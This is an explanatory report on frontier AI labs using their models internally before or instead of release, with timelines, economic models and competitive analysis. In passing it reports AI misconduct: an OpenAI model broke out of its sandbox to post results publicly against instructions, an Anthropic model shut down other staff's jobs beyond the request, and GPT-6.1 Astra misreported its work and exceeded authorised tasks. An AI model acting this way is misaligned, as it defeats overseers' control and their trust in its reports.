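# Internal deployment of frontier AI models as a move rivals cannot observe

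## What is internal deployment, and why is it hard to see?

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model for real work inside the company that built it. The term comes up mostly in discussions of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Besides selling access to their models, these companies use them in their own research, because a model that writes good software can write the software that trains the next model. Staff can use a new model for weeks or months before customers get it, which gives them a better tool than anyone outside can buy.

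When a company releases a model to customers or the general public, anyone with an account can try it and compare it with others. Outsiders have no such access to a model deployed only internally. A competitor, official or newspaper reader who judges the company by its latest product may therefore underestimate how advanced its models are, and has few ways of finding out by how much.

### From training run to release

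A language model's training starts with pretraining, a long computation in which thousands of chips adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts text well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early knowledge of a new pretraining run as sensitive business information that could reach competitors. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described its largest run ever, which trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

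The later stages are easiest to follow with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks published with the model, dates several of them. After pretraining came post-training, which turned a text predictor into an assistant that behaves as Anthropic wants. Staff saved and tested snapshots of the model along the way, and early signs suggested it was unusually capable. This work involves few outsiders. Anthropic hires workers through data platforms to rate answers and attack its models, and some of them may handle a new model's output without learning which model it is.

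Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons. So some officials and specialists knew of the model before its launch.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model, while specialists from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it published the system card and described a limited release to a small, chosen group of outside organisations. In the 42 days between, its employees worked with early versions of a model that the company considered a striking leap over its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. Some outside pilot users had early versions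 too.

The chosen partners maintain important software infrastructure, and the terms allowed them to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic did not release the model more widely because it judged its hacking abilities too strong. Hardly anyone could use it, even though more than 200 pages about it were now public.

OpenAI discussed GPT-6 Astra publicly well before its launch. On 7 August 2026 the company disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and would slow its development until it had the right safeguards. It also gave the US administration notice, which a White House official called voluntary, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and reserved its most advanced hacking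 abilities for a small group of testers. Two days later a limited set of organisations received Astra. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The public therefore knew about Astra nearly four weeks before its launch. The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, then a period of restricted use, then wider availability inside the company as a coding agent (a program that carries out multi-step software tasks on its own). The section gives no dates for these steps, so a reader cannot work out from it how long staff had access to Astra before its launch.

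A developer may also never release a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, allows that some models are used in-house before their public release, as GPT-4 was for six months, and that others may stay in-house for their entire lifetime. By November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether their newest models should be released to the public or kept for internal use only, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relayed an Axios report with more than two dozen sources. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

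### Where the definition draws its lines

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". This is the most common definition. The word "exclusively" rules out limited release, so Mythos Preview no longer met the definition once Anthropic's partners had access to it.

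Testing is harder to separate from internal deployment, since testers also have access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development, the phase in which a tool exists but is not yet operational. In practice, a company testing a model uses its output only to score it, while a company that has deployed the model uses the output in its work, for example by merging the code or acting on the analysis. On this reading, the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was testing, and its developer's staff were deploying it when they used it in their ordinary work from 24 February.

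Testing and internal use also turn up different things. Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed early versions of a model internally, partly because its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers. It then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and the model shut down every similar job on the server, including those of other staff. This account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders have no independent record to check it against.

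Charnock and colleagues deliberately reject the Apollo definition. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. A public model that writes its developer's training code therefore meets their definition but not Apollo's. The broader definition suits someone worried about accidents inside the company. Whether a model is exclusive to the company is the better test for judging who is ahead, because a rival can buy a public model and see how good it is. Even then, the public model can differ from what the company uses itself. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes in-house systems with permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch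 training runs.

### What the model does at home

Much of the work done by internally deployed models is programming. Stix and colleagues cite Google, which by 2024 was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and OpenAI's own staff now use Astra as a coding agent. Programming overlaps with research, because an AI experiment largely consists of writing code, starting a run on the company's computers and reading the results. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure cited in Liberty's newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). The figure doesn't measure the quality of the agents' work.

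Models also produce training data. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. Models also help build their successors directly. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for later Codex releases. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

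Stix and colleagues describe this as a loop in which researchers and their models build a better model, which then helps them build the next one faster. If the loop works, a hidden model is worth more to its owner than a hidden product would be, because it also speeds up the development of later models. How much AI speeds up research is contested, and most of the figures come from the developers.

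Access inside the company varies as well. Stix and colleagues imagine three cases, in which the whole staff, selected teams, or only a few people at the top have access. In the narrowest case, even most employees would not know how good the company's best model was.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone asks a strong model, the teacher, a very large number of questions and trains a second model, the student, to answer in the same way. The student gains part of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the original cost, and it can be much smaller and cheaper to run. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, so it can be done without access to the teacher's weights.

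A rival can try to distil any model it can query, including every publicly released one, by training its own model on the answers. It can't do this with a model that never leaves the company. Developers also distil their own models. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large base model, hold it back because release is uneconomical and "risks distillation", and distil it themselves into the cheaper models they sell. That is one participant's forecast, but of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected public deployment. If the forecast is right, outsiders can test only the distilled models and have to guess what the larger one can do.

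### Observed and hidden moves

Suppose companies A and B both sell models that score 50 on a test of ability. On the same day, each finishes a new model that scores 60. Company A releases its model, while Company B uses its model for its own research without announcing it.

A has made an observed move, one that rivals see at once. B can buy access that afternoon, run the test and find the 60. It now knows that its own best model is level with A's product, and its only remaining doubt is whether A has something better at home. B has made a hidden move, one that rivals do not see when it happens. A looks at B's product, finds 50, and concludes that it leads by 10 points. The true lead is zero. (Game theorists call the two kinds of move noisy and silent, after models of duels in which a duellist may or may not hear the other's shot.)

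A more careful A would know that companies use models before they sell them, so it might put a probability *p* on B having an equal model in-house. Its expected lead is then 10 × (1 − *p*) points. If *p* is one half, the expected lead is 5 points, although the real lead is either 0 or 10. Watching B's products will not improve the estimate, because B sells the same 50-point model whether or not it has a better one. B can also distil A's new model, while A can distil only B's old one.

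When B releases its model, A learns that B had it, but not for how long unless B publishes a date, as Anthropic did. Astra was a similar case. Two days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, called the model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and claimed that some plans had moved forward by six months, in a post that Liberty reproduces. He has a product to promote, so the six-month figure deserves some caution. Rivals had known since August that the model existed, but they heard this estimate of its value only once they could buy it.

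### Rivals, regulators and the public

Rivals want to know how far a developer has progressed so they can decide how fast to move and how much to spend, but they are also the people the developer most wants to hide this from. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on computing power, for example, would expose a company's research strategy, and that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own.

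Regulators are concerned instead with whether the model could do serious harm while it works inside the company. An official can ask who checks the code a model writes without knowing which company is ahead, and the company can answer confidentially. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, already requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, though Charnock and colleagues find that the law does not specify which facts about internal deployments developers must disclose.

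The public bears the risks of internal deployment but has the least access to information about it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models, lists theft of a model, misuse by employees and a model pursuing unintended goals as risks that can arise before release. METR argues that people exposed to such risks deserve to know what the developer is doing about them. Information about a model's abilities can also protect people directly, since someone who knows that a model can produce photorealistic images of any scene will be slower to trust a photograph. METR concedes that secrecy gives some security, because a model is harder to target when outsiders know less about it. The larger difficulty is that a developer can brief a regulator privately but cannot inform the public without also informing its rivals.

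## How far ahead of public models have internal models been?

In the cases that developers have disclosed, models became available outside the company between six weeks and more than a year after their first known internal date, and some never have. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, similarly describes frontier companies using their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release.

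Seven cases have enough published detail to compare. Each delay below starts at the earliest internal date the developer has published or implied. A plus sign means the delay was at least that long.

| Model or system | Earliest known internal date | What outsiders got | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | 6 to 7 |
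| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Developed late 2022 | Preview for a few partners, announced 29 March 2024 | 15+ to the announcement |
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | In use by May 2024 | Announcement and early access for chosen academics, 14 May 2025 | 12+ |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026; first public model of its class, 9 June 2026 | 1.4 to partners, 3.5 to the public |
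| Long-horizon model (OpenAI) | By about 20 May 2026 | Nothing by 20 July 2026 | 2+, not released |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026 | Nothing; disclosed 14 August 2026 | Never released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No date published | Nothing; October launch cancelled 28 September 2026 | Never released |

Mythos Preview is the only one of the seven models whose developer has published the date staff began using it widely. For the others, outsiders have to estimate the date from the end of training, an announcement or a remark about past use. GPT-6 Astra is not included because OpenAI has not said when it first used the model internally, though the company's August disclosure means the delay was at least 27 days.

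### Three older cases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it seven months later. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that its own staff had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. The analysis of the European AI law put this in-house use at six months, which is consistent with those dates. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, while GPT-4 was still unreleased, and ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, so rivals who hurried to answer it that winter were responding to a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

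In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI used it to make the preset voices in its public products, so millions of people could hear its output. But only a small group of partners could use it to clone a voice, and the public didn't learn of it until March 2024.

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. By the time Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, Google's data centres had been using a scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve for over a year. Google said the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. AlphaEvolve had also found a way to speed up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

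Customers could use Gemini models at the time, but testing them would not have revealed AlphaEvolve, because the advance was in the system around the models. A rival who compares only models will miss this kind of lead.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company gave it to chosen partners on 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that on 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it did not match Mythos Preview, which the public still could not use. Anthropic's own chart showed the weaker Opus 4.7 beating OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests.

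The public got a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to the Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. The delay was therefore three and a half months for most work, but the public still did not have the full model in those four areas. Anthropic still restricts the Mythos line and offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to organisations it has vetted.

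### OpenAI's long-horizon model, May to July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so the model existed by then. OpenAI has not published the date when staff first used it.

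OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of staff under monitoring, but paused access after seeing behaviour that its tests had missed. It then built new tests from the failures, retrained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. By 20 July, limited access had been back for "several weeks". OpenAI therefore had the model for at least two months, but its staff could use it for only part of that time.

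One of the incidents partly shows how far this model was ahead of OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), which improved the result significantly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its method.

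OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those records was set by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, a public model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, and it drew on an idea from OpenAI's internal model.

OpenAI's post gives no benchmark scores for the model and does not link it to a product. Although outsiders can count the months, they cannot compare the model with any model on sale.

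### Models with no release

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It described two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely. Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

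Anthropic staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and they find it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release the model. It told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Most such versions are presumably experiments that nobody relies on for daily work, but staff adopted Model 2. Rivals had no official word of that for at least the 30 days between the end of the reporting period and publication.

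In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called Model 2 probably the best model in the world. He suggests that Anthropic may be holding it back because it is too specialised in Anthropic's own tasks to be a good product, because it is too dangerous, or because the company worries that releasing it would speed up other developers. Anthropic's statement about exploratory versions does not settle which of these applies.

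GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, since OpenAI had planned to sell it, with a launch in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex due in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company shelved the launch on 28 September because internal tests had gone badly. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

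OpenAI has not said publicly whether staff used GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary work, beyond testing it, before or after that decision. Fifty days later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra available to customers. OpenAI put the new model 5.2 percentage points ahead on a test of professional work. The public saw one step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, but OpenAI could study the intermediate model throughout.

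### What unnamed employees told Axios

The strongest claim about the present gap comes from anonymous sources. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article, which revealed the debate about keeping new models in-house, drew on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that some people wanted to stop training new ones.

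In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

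The report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because it draws on two dozen sources, and both companies had already presented mathematical results from unreleased models before it appeared. The size of the gap is less certain, since "far more powerful" is not a measurement and both spokespeople talked about safety and the pace of releases instead. If the description is accurate and current, OpenAI's internal models were far more powerful than GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had released only a week before the report.

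People who want a halt to training may be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who see nothing unusual. Mills writes that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Her report is good evidence that a gap between internal and public models exists and that employees worry about it, but weak evidence of how large it is.

### From months to capability

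A two-month lead means a larger gap in ability when models improve quickly. One way to measure that gap is by task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In 2026 both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that task horizons double roughly every four months, though the institute measured tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, an internal model that is *m* months ahead has a horizon 2^(*m*/4) times as long as the public model's.

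The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives another way to measure the lead. It combines many tests into one score. The top score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so each month of lead corresponds to about 1.2 points.

| Lead in months | Task horizon multiplied by | Points on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Mythos Preview, to partners) | 1.3 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
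| 2 (long-horizon model, minimum) | 1.4 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| 3.5 (Mythos Preview, to the public) | 1.8 | 4.1 to 4.4 |
| 6 (GPT-4) | 2.8 | 7 to 7.5 |

If the public model can handle tasks that take a person ten hours, a six-month lead would mean the internal model can handle tasks that take 28.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If horizons double every three months, close to the rate METR measured in January 2026 for the period since 2024, a six-month delay corresponds to a factor of 4 in horizon. If they double every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, the factor is only 1.8. The slower rate fits GPT-4 better, so its row shows how large a gap in horizon the same delay would produce now.

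The conversion also works only if each new model lands on the trend, and Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, which uses some private tests, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. When it released Opus 4.7, the company placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line of its earlier models and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, or a third of a point in the nine days between the two models' announcements, so the model that Anthropic's staff and partners had was about 4.5 points ahead of the best one it sold to everybody. That gap equals four months of progress at the old pace, whereas the 42 days of purely internal and pilot use would correspond to less than two points.

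Anthropic attributes the jump to factors other than AI speeding up its research, though it is less confident of this than it was for any earlier model. A rival who measured the lead by counting days would have underestimated it by more than half.

Model 2 is closer to the trend. It scores 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, which thezvi reads as about a month of progress. He suspects this estimate is too low, because Anthropic may not have trained the model in general skills it did not need for in-house work. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but a gain of 12.5 points is harder to put down to chance.

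If a developer holds back a model because it is good at research, its research score matters most to rivals, and a general index may hide most of its lead over public models.

Anthropic itself has trouble with these measurements. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the company's most concrete tests, leaving it with noisy trends and staff opinions. By August it wrote that those tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Even with every date in the table above, neither an outsider nor the developer would know exactly how large these leads were.

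### When the public ranking is wrong

On Epoch's index, the median top model has held the lead for about seven weeks before another passed it. At the current pace, scores rise about 2 points in that time. The public got a Mythos-class model 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, a delay more than twice as long as the median lead. A model held back that long could take the lead and lose it before customers tried it.

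Internal models change the ranking of companies only if some companies are far enough ahead of their own public models than others. Suppose company A's best public model scores 165 and company B's scores 163. If both companies are six months ahead internally, each gains about 7 points and A still leads. If A instead releases its models after two months and B after six, A's best internal model scores about 167.4 and B's about 170.3, which puts B ahead by nearly 3 points. The order flips when B's internal lead over its public model, in points, exceeds A's by more than the public gap between the two companies.

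In this example A looks stronger because it releases sooner. Companies that release promptly will tend to do well in public tables, while one that delays a launch for safety reasons will fall in the rankings without having become less capable.

The lead of internal models over public ones can vary considerably within one company. On Anthropic's own index, its best internal model was about 4.5 points ahead of its best widely available one in April, but a few months later Model 2 was only 1.5 points above Mythos 5. That change of about 3 points is larger than the 2 points that the median seven-week stay at the top corresponds to.

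In late May 2026, outsiders knew that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which only its partners could test, and that OpenAI had the long-horizon model, which nobody outside the company could test. Anthropic had published scores for its model, while OpenAI had published a mathematical result. Public rankings did not directly compare either model, and there was no common test for deciding which company was ahead.

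Some observers already try to rank the companies by their internal work. In August, when OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra, an analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it did not pause internally. That judgement depends on how fast each company is working internally, which he could see no better than any other outsider. Delaying a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model.

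### The leads that nobody can count

The table of cases contains only leads that somebody later disclosed, and the more a company wants to hide a model, the less likely that model is to appear. Suppose a company holds back four models for one, two, three and nine months, and never mentions the one it held for nine. Outsiders who average the known delays would get two months, but the true average is 3.75 months.

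Counting unfinished leads as complete causes a similar error, making the typical lead look shorter than it is. When OpenAI wrote about its long-horizon model in July, it had held the model for at least two months, and that lead would have grown for as long as the model stayed internal. Model 2 has no release date, so its full lead cannot be calculated.

The known cases may also overstate the usual lead, because they lean towards striking models and long waits before release. Anthropic dated the first internal use of Mythos Preview while describing the special review it carried out before that use. Developers rarely publish such dates for ordinary upgrades, which may reach customers within a few weeks of reaching staff. The known cases come from only three companies, and the lack of cases from other developers is not evidence that they release everything at once.

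Regular reporting narrows these gaps but does not close them. SiliconANGLE puts the interval between Anthropic's risk reports at three to six months, and the August report covers events only up to 15 July. If staff had started using a new model on 16 July, the next scheduled report would have come between mid-November and mid-February, so rivals could have gone four to seven months without official word of it. At the current pace, task horizons would double or more than triple in that time.

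## Why would a developer keep its best model for itself?

A developer that keeps a finished model in-house gives up the revenue from selling it. Companies that have done so have mostly cited safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer may also have commercial reasons to hold a model back. A model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner as a tool than as a product, and rivals can't copy a model they can't query. A company can have both kinds of reason, so outsiders who see a delay usually can't tell which mattered more.

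### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger put the question to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. One participant predicted that companies would hold back large models and sell distilled ones. The interviewers invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 who agreed through published work on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven participants worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. All were anonymous.

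Respondents were asked to suppose that AI systems could significantly speed up AI research, and to say whether organisations would release such systems or keep them internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company or on what governments did.

Field and colleagues also counted how many transcripts contained each reason.

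| Points towards | Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Keeping | Computing power is scarce, and research needs it | 10 |
| Keeping | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Releasing | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Releasing | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Releasing | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Releasing | Customers know uses that the developer does not | 4 |
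| Releasing | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

The same person could give reasons on both sides, so these counts don't show how many people held each view. Ten transcripts mention financial pressure, but only four participants expected public release, so at least six people who saw the pressure did not expect it to lead to release. One startup founder did, pointing out that holding a model back is expensive for companies that must raise another $20 billion every year.

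The seven transcripts about government are weaker evidence for public release than their place in the table suggests. One researcher at a frontier developer thought the FBI would raid a company that hoarded such a model, while others expected reporting rules, testing and compulsory access for government agencies. Those measures would show the model to officials without giving it to customers or rivals.

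The study's abstract gives a higher figure than the ten out of 20. It states that 17 of the 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". This claim is broader because it includes coding models, counts government use as internal, and describes a gradual shift. Someone who expects a company to sell a weak version and keep the strong one would fit the 17 but belong with the six mixed answers. Field and colleagues do not identify the 17. Even if they include the ten and all six who gave mixed answers, that makes only 16, so at least one must have expected release or given no clear answer. Depending on the wording, between 40% and 68% of the participants expected the strongest models to be kept for internal use.

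The sample leans towards people who already took self-improving AI seriously, since many had published on it or came through the interviewers' own network. Field alone devised the categories from the transcripts, and no one else checked them. The team then had Anthropic's Claude assign each transcript to a category, which produced the split of 10, 6 and 4. The participants from frontier developers were all research scientists, but executives usually decide on releases. The interviews therefore give a good list of motives, but only a rough idea of how often each will prevail.

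### How to divide scarce chips

A chip that is answering a customer's question cannot run an experiment at the same time. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power *K*, uses *x* of it for research and sells the rest. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of the research and *S*(*K* − *x*) the value of the sales. The total is highest where

*V*′(*x*) = *S*′(*K* − *x*),

which means that the last unit of computing power is worth as much in research as in sales. If it is worth more in research, the company should serve fewer customers, and if it is worth more in sales, the company should run fewer experiments.

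*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to spending within research. In its model, an efficient company divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI models so that the last dollar spent on each buys equal progress. Adding sales as another use for chips gives the rule above.

A former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do $1,000,000 worth of AI researchers' work. A company that got this return on all its computing would sell access only if customers paid at least ten times what the computing cost. However, the figure describes a typical or early unit of computing, and how much a company should sell depends on the value of the last unit it keeps for research. Suppose the first $100,000 of computing replaces $1,000,000 of salaries and each further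 $100,000 replaces half as much as the one before, so the next three blocks replace $500,000, $250,000 and $125,000. If customers would pay $150,000 for each block, the company should keep the first three for research and sell the rest. It could therefore have a large business selling access even with a tenfold return on the first block.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, describes an experiment that gives a rough check on the tenfold figure. The task was to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic scored the results by how much of a measurable performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. At an assumed $1 million a year per researcher, the two humans cost about $38,000 for that week. The computing would therefore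 have replaced about twice its cost in salaries if the agents had only matched the humans, and about nine times its cost if credit is proportional to the gap closed. However, the humans had chosen a problem that was easy to score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. A tenfold return is believable for the tasks that suit agents best, but those tasks make up much less than a whole research budget.

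According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model), valued at the prices customers pay. The heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year respectively. If OpenAI could have sold the same capacity at those prices, its managers must have thought the research use was worth at least as much. If some of the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the real cost was lower.

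Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the median had levelled off at around $150 to $165 a day before jumping to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the better model nearly quadrupled research demand for chips just weeks before OpenAI needed chips to serve it to the public.

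Another of OpenAI's figures suggests that research can use a lot of computing before its value falls. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

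Revenue gives a developer a reason to release its best model instead, because it pays for next year's chips. In the fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI brings a firm more revenue, which it spends on chips and data that improve its next model. A company that sells nothing breaks that loop unless investors make up the difference. They note that AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment, which lets them hold back a model for longer than their sales alone would allow.

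A chip shortage gives a company reason to sell less access to its best model, but not to withhold it entirely. The company could raise the price until the last unit of computing power used for customers earned as much as the last unit used for research. However, some of the keenest buyers would be rival developers, since the model's help with research is worth about as much to them as to the company. The company would have to subtract the harm from their faster progress from whatever they paid. Withholding the model entirely therefore makes most sense when the developer fears its competitors, which is also the reason that came up most often in the interviews.

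### What exclusive use is worth

Let *u* be the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster a developer's research runs with a model's help than without it. In *T* months, a developer with the model does the work of *uT* months, while a rival without it does *T*. The gain from exclusive use is therefore

(*u* − 1)*T* months.

If the developer's research runs 1.3 times as fast for six months, it does 7.8 months of research while its rival does 6, a gain of 1.8 months. The next table uses three of the delays between internal and outside access described earlier.

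| Months of exclusive use | Gain if *u* = 1.1 | Gain if *u* = 1.3 | Gain if *u* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Mythos Preview, to partners) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.5 (Mythos Preview, to the public) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 (GPT-4) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 |

If a developer works *u* times as fast with a model it keeps to itself for *T* months, it gains (*u* − 1)*T* months of progress over a rival with no comparable help. In practice, rivals use their own models or buy access to public ones. If those give them a speed-up of *v*, the gain is only (*u* − *v*)*T*. With *u* at 1.3 and *v* at 1.2, six months of exclusive use brings a gain of 0.6 months. Most surveys ask staff how much faster they work than they would with no AI at all, so the results overstate the advantage of keeping one particular model back.

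The limited supply of chips for experiments reduces the gain further. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still occupies chips for hours or weeks. If a team has enough chips for ten large experiments a month and its agents start producing code for 40, the team benefits only if the agents also help it choose the best ten.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a formula for this. If AI makes a share *s* of research *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

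*u* = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If staff do 30% of the process by hand and AI makes that part four times faster, the overall speedup *u* is 1 / (0.7 + 0.075), or about 1.3. Even infinitely fast agents would raise *u* only to 1.43, a gain of 2.6 months of progress over half a year.

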